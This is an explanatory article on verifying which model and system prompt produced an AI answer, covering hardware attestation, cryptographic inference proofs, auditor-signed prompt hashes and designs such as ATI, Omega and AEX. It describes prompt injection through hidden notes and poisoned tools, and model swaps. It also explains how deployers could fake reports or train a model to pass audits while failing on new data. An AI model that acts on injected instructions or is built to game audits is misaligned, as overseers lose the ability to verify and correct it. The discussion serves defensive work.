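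Microsoft's Azure cloud has gone furthest towards doing both. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its confidential inference service has a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and even the system prompt. Shiina and colleagues mention similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most customers of the big AI companies can't use anything like this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, found that none of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic offered attested answers through its API. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but their main AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't pass the protection on to customers. The survey concludes that companies could adapt what they already have if a regulator gave them two or three years.

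OpenAI has been testing a related service, Private Safety Processing, since August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews the service, which looks for signs of misuse across a customer's requests without OpenAI keeping the content. Axios reported that OpenAI was testing it with early business customers and would receive only a narrow safety signal. If it works as planned, customers will know more about who can see their data, but they won't necessarily learn anything about the instructions or the model behind an answer.

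An ordinary user could make little use of an attestation even where one exists. An app could check it automatically in milliseconds, but it would need a trustworthy list of expected measurements, and somebody has to have read the code behind each one. In practice the user would be trusting whoever maintains the list.

Wrappers add a further difficulty. If the airline bought attested answers from a model provider, the attestation would go to the airline's server, not to the passenger. The airline could forward it, but x would be everything the server had sent to the model, including the secret system prompt, so the passenger couldn't recompute d. To be useful to the passenger, the attestation would also have to cover the airline's own software and include a separate hash of the prompt.

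### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a *commitment* to its model, which is a short code tied to one exact set of weights, and sends each reply with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the person checking it learns nothing else about the weights. This suits closed models, because outsiders can't run a reference copy of them.

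The main problem is the time a proof takes, though it has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take roughly nine seconds.

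Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system from the same month. The cost figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times, across three models |
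| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks by default | One token | The whole reply |

The two cost figures have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That is affordable for an occasional audit but not for every message to a help bot. A provider using FlashProve would need 72 to 94% more GPU time even if it proved only one reply in a hundred. Attestation adds far less overhead, with increases of less than 1% in KNOX and up to 38% in Proof-of-Guardrail.

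FlashProve and Sable also prove a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. They replace the usual rounded decimals, which can vary between runs, with exact whole-number calculations. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to describe what customers get.

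Song's FlashProve-Next would avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply, and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. The prototype took 450 seconds on a graphics processor to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also saves time by checking random samples, but gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

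People still need to read the code even when cryptography is used. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic had a computer check the mathematics behind FlashProve but does not promise that the paper, the checked mathematics and the working program all match. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in AI services, still lists verifying closed models at production scale as an open problem.

Song's design is the most relevant to a wrapper because the provider's commitment also covers hidden prompts. The airline's passenger could check that the bot had used the prompt the provider had committed to, but would not learn what it contained about vouchers.

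## Attesting a system prompt: what a matching hash proves

A company can check a system prompt much faster than it can prove a whole computation. It hashes the prompt the chatbot is using and compares the result with the hash of an approved version, which takes well under a millisecond. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built this check into a security system for AI agents that send requests to other organisations' agents, and measured how many attacks it stopped.

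### Swapped models and altered prompts

ATI checks who sent a request, whether a trusted organisation vouches for the sender, and what the agent may read or change. Just before the agent's model runs, ATI also compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with an approved record. It blocks the model from running if any of them doesn't match.

The researchers simulated eight organisations with agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid, and used two of them for the security tests. They ran each attack on five models with five wordings, three times each, which normally gave 75 trials. A panel of five judge models then voted on whether the attack had failed. These are the results for four of the 14 attacks:

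| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Running an agent on a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing the web-search tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in notes the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Without the check, nothing stopped the model swap because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, performed the task. The 27% for altered prompts came from trials where the model refused the added instruction. Such refusals are unreliable protection. In the attack with hidden notes, two models never refused and another refused 93% of the time.

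The two 100% figures for models and prompts are less impressive than they look, because the comparison will catch any edit if it uses the prompt that is actually running. The experiments show that ATI made the comparison at the right moment, but not that an attacker couldn't give it the wrong prompt.

### What the simulation left out

Nguyen and Husain ran the agents and the check in a single process on one computer, so the check could read each agent's configuration directly. They left out signed reports because there was no separate, untrusted machine. In practice, the airline's server would be such a machine. It could use the voucher prompt and report the approved prompt's hash simply by copying it.

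The model check has a similar weakness. One of the five models was GPT-4o-mini, whose weights only OpenAI holds, so ATI can only have compared the model's name. A reseller that sold another model as GPT-4o-mini would have passed the check.

ATI also checked only the first agent a request reached. If the airline's help bot passed a question to a separate refunds agent, the refunds agent could have a different prompt without anyone noticing.

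The software package the researchers released fixes some of this. An organisation can write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the digital identity it issues to an agent. Each request from that agent must then include a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiving organisation compares with the approved record. But the computer that hosts the agent produces the report, so, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge, the package can detect an unauthorised edit on an honest host but not a false report from a dishonest one. Their results also come from the simulation, not the package.

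The package is designed to check the agent that makes a request. If the airline's help bot asked a hotel's agent for a room, the hotel could check the bot. A passenger using the bot would get no report, because the passenger is the one making the request. The airline would also decide which prompt counts as approved, so a bot whose approved prompt included the voucher instruction would always pass.

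The package writes its reports in a standard attestation format called the Entity Attestation Token. In a draft proposal to the body that maintains internet standards, Messous (2026) notes that this format defines no fields for AI. The draft would add fields for the model's integrity, the origin of its training data and the rules for its use. Until companies agree on such fields, one company's software may not recognise another's prompt hash.

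### An auditor who signs the hash

A matching hash shows that a prompt hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the prompt was acceptable then. If the airline published its prompt, as xAI does with Grok's, passengers could judge the wording and use the hash to check that the bot was running the same text. If the airline wants to keep the prompt secret, an independent auditor could read it on the passengers' behalf.

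*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for models. An auditor tests a secret model and may sign the company's commitment to it. As with FlashProve, customers then receive cryptographic proofs that their answers come from that model.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes an attestation system that signs a hash tying together the system prompt, model, inputs and output. Duddu and He ran it on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. They assume that the owner of a secret prompt will publish a commitment for others to check against.

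For the airline, these ideas could work as follows:

1. The airline gives the auditor its prompt, p, and a long random number, s, known as a *salt*. The auditor computes c = Hash(s, p).
2. The auditor reads the prompt and tests the bot. If both are acceptable, the auditor signs a statement that contains c, the measurement m of the program that runs the bot, the criteria for approval and an expiry date.
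3. The airline runs that program in a trusted execution environment. The program loads s and p, computes c, and puts p in front of every message.
4. The passenger's app sends a new random number, n, with the message x. The reply, r, comes with a hardware-signed document that contains m, c, n and Hash(x, r).
5. The app checks the hardware's signature and the auditor's signature. It compares m and c with the auditor's statement, and n and Hash(x, r) with its own record of the conversation.

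The program's measurement, m, is needed because c is public. Without it, the airline could copy c from the auditor's statement and send it with replies generated with another prompt. The random number n prevents the airline from reusing a document it obtained before changing the prompt.

The app has to come from someone other than the airline, because the airline could make its own web page display a green tick whatever the result. A check at the start of each session is enough only if the program can't load a new prompt partway through. Otherwise, every reply needs a signature. Duddu and He reduce the overhead by having the hardware attest once to a signing key that exists only inside the protected area. The program then signs later replies with that key.

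If all the checks pass, the passenger knows that the bot is using the prompt the auditor read. The auditor still decides whether that prompt is acceptable. An auditor who looked only for abusive or dangerous instructions could honestly approve a prompt that promotes vouchers, so the criteria in the signed statement matter as much as the hash. A useful criterion for the passenger would be that the prompt contains no instruction to favour an option worth less to the customer.

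The auditor's statement should also cover the model, because a model fine-tuned to push vouchers could do so even with a harmless prompt. Testing the fine-tune is harder than reading the prompt. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knew the test data in advance could train a model to score above 99% in the audit and below 30% on new data of the same kind. The same model produced both scores, so making the company commit to a model gave no protection. Six of the nine published audit schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. An auditor should therefore have the airline commit to its model and prompt before revealing any test questions, and should write new questions for each audit.

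Some deployers may not want to show their prompt even to an auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor examines private material inside a trusted execution environment and answers an outside party's questions about it. Without seeing an airline's prompt, the outsider could ask whether it mentions vouchers. However, the AI auditor might misunderstand the prompt, and the airline could try to influence the auditor by hiding instructions in it.

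### Prompts assembled for each user

The arrangement above assumes that the airline's prompt is a fixed text, but many products assemble theirs when they start. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a coding agent that tests a condition for each section of its prompt, leaves out the sections that don't apply, sorts the rest by priority and joins them. A prompt with ten optional sections could take 1,024 forms, each with its own hash, even before the software added a date or a user's name.

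Google's Gemini CLI works similarly. For *Arbiter* (2026), an analysis of three coding agents' prompts, researchers had to write a program to assemble Gemini CLI's prompt. They switched on every optional section they could, producing 245 lines that may not match what any particular user gets. The prompt for OpenAI's Codex CLI is a plain text file, so a single hash would be enough for that file.

An auditor could deal with a changing prompt by signing its template and the code that fills it in, but would then have to consider what might go in each blank. A blank for the departure date is fairly safe if the code accepts only dates, but a blank for "current offers" could hold the entire voucher instruction.

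The auditor would have to approve the rules for choosing sections as well as the sections themselves. Otherwise, the airline could use only approved sections and still leave out the one with the instruction to mention refunds.

### Text that arrives after the prompt

A hash of the system prompt doesn't cover the passages that a search program copies from the airline's refund policy, or the results of a booking lookup. In ATI's results, the attack that hid an instruction in an agent's notes was as successful with the prompt check as without it. The airline could move its voucher instruction from the prompt to the policy file, and c would stay the same.

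The auditor could add a hash of the policy file to the signed statement, though the airline would then need approval for every policy update. Tool results don't exist until the passenger asks a question, so the program can't compare them with an approved text, but it can record them.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the protected program hashes the model's complete input, including the system prompt and the applicant's document. If the airline did the same and kept the inputs, an auditor could later confirm what the model had received before it recommended the voucher. This would help settle a complaint, but it wouldn't warn the passenger during the conversation.

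If the airline's program sends its prompt to an outside model, the model provider may add its own text, as OpenAI seems to do with GPT-5. The airline's attestation would cover only what its program sent.

### Short prompts that people can guess

A hash doesn't hide a text that someone can guess, because an observer could hash likely texts until one matched. Guan (2026) warns of this in *AEX*, a design for signing requests to AI services and their replies.

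Suppose the airline publishes the plain hash of a one-sentence prompt, and a competitor knows everything in it except the voucher value and refund amount. If both are whole-dollar amounts below $1,000, there are about a million possible prompts, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds.

A random 128-bit salt s prevents this, because the competitor would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of s for every possible prompt. Guan also recommends a random number, but in AEX the customer chooses it, which protects the customer's request from other people. To hide a system prompt from customers, the airline has to choose the salt and share it only with the auditor.

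If the hash were unsalted, anyone who extracted the airline's prompt could hash the recovered text, and a match would show that the text was exactly right. This would remove much of the doubt about extracted prompts, but only for perfect copies, which JustAsk rarely produced.

### Harmless edits that break the match

If the airline corrects a phone number in its prompt, c changes and the passenger's app raises an alarm. The app can't distinguish this edit from a new voucher instruction. Passengers who saw many such alarms would probably start to ignore them.

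Guan avoids some needless mismatches by converting each request to a standard layout before hashing it. Extra spaces between data fields, or a number written as 1.0 instead of 1, then don't change the hash, but any change to the wording of the prompt still does.

AEX can also record permitted changes. A trusted company that alters a request on its way to the model signs a receipt with the hashes of the old and new versions. An auditor could issue similar receipts for edits to a system prompt, so that the app would accept the corrected phone number. The auditor would still have to read every edit.

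An airline sometimes needs to change its chatbot's prompt within minutes, for example when a storm grounds its flights. It could post the new prompt's hash in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, start using the prompt at once and show it to the auditor later. Passengers would have less protection in the meantime, but the airline couldn't pass off a different prompt to the auditor as the one it had used.

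### Omega, AEX and the grant-evaluation design

Three designs go beyond the system prompt, and they cover different parts of a configuration:

| | Omega | AEX | Grant-evaluation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Measured | Not covered | Measured |
| Fine-tuning | Adapters measured separately | Not covered | Only as part of the model's weights |
| System prompt | Template measured if it is in the agent's code | Only if it is in the signed request | Template measured |
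| Documents and tools | Tool calls logged | Hidden retrieval not covered | Submitted document and full model input hashed |
| Message and reply | Both measured | Link between them signed | Both hashed and signed |
| Testing | Incomplete prototype on real hardware | Simulated AI service | None |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for agents that combine parts from several companies. Omega measures the model and the agent's code, and separately measures any adapters used to fine-tune the model. Measuring the adapters closes a gap in a prompt check, because a deployer could keep the approved prompt and base model but put its commercial bias in an adapter.

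In the researchers' sample application, the prompt is part of the agent's code, with blanks for the user's request and the lists of available tools and agents. Measuring the code therefore covers the template but not what fills the blanks. Omega measures the user's input separately.

Omega saves time by reusing measurements of parts that haven't changed. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but the system can store these results. Attesting a user's input and the output took about 0.2 seconds.

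Bodea and colleagues used an automated proof tool to check their attestation protocol. The proof shows that if the hardware works correctly, a valid report means a genuine Omega system produced the result. The proof covers the design, but the researchers tested the prototype without the verified startup process or the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from Omega's software. The design also relies on each part behaving as expected once Omega has validated it. As with a prompt hash, someone else has to judge whether the adapter was acceptable.

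AEX is easier to adopt because it needs no special hardware. The AI service adds a signed field to each reply, linking it to the customer's request. If a company in the middle changes either the request or the reply without a receipt, the signature no longer matches. The customer can also list fields it left empty, so filling one in also breaks the match.

This would help the airline more than its passengers. If the model provider signed its replies, the airline could check that the plugin company had passed on its system prompt unaltered. But Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used, or that the provider added no hidden prompt or retrieved text. A receipt records only the changes a company chooses to declare. In Guan's tests with a simulated AI service, checking a reply typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

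The grant-evaluation design is the closest of the three to an auditor-signed prompt. A public agency uses a language model to help score applications and wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Before the evaluations begin, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and supporting software, and puts the list in a public log so that it can't quietly change the rules afterwards.

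For each application, the protected program signs a record that ties these measurements to the submitted document, the time and the model's assessment. An applicant who suspects that the agency used different rules can appeal, and an independent auditor can check the record without revealing the model to the applicant. The airline could similarly give each passenger a signed record of the conversation, which the passenger would need to check only if there was a dispute.

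*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* gives no measurements of speed or cost. It acknowledges that if the scoring rules are biased, a valid attestation record shows only that the agency applied them consistently. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the approved list itself, so the paper recommends that an independent body keep it.

Omega and the grant-evaluation design both need access to the model's weights to measure them. If the airline's bot runs on GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the airline can attest its own program and prompt, but only OpenAI could measure the model. An AEX-style signature from OpenAI would be weaker evidence than a measurement, but it would show that OpenAI's service had received a request for GPT-5 and sent that reply. A reseller that substituted another company's model couldn't produce such a signature.
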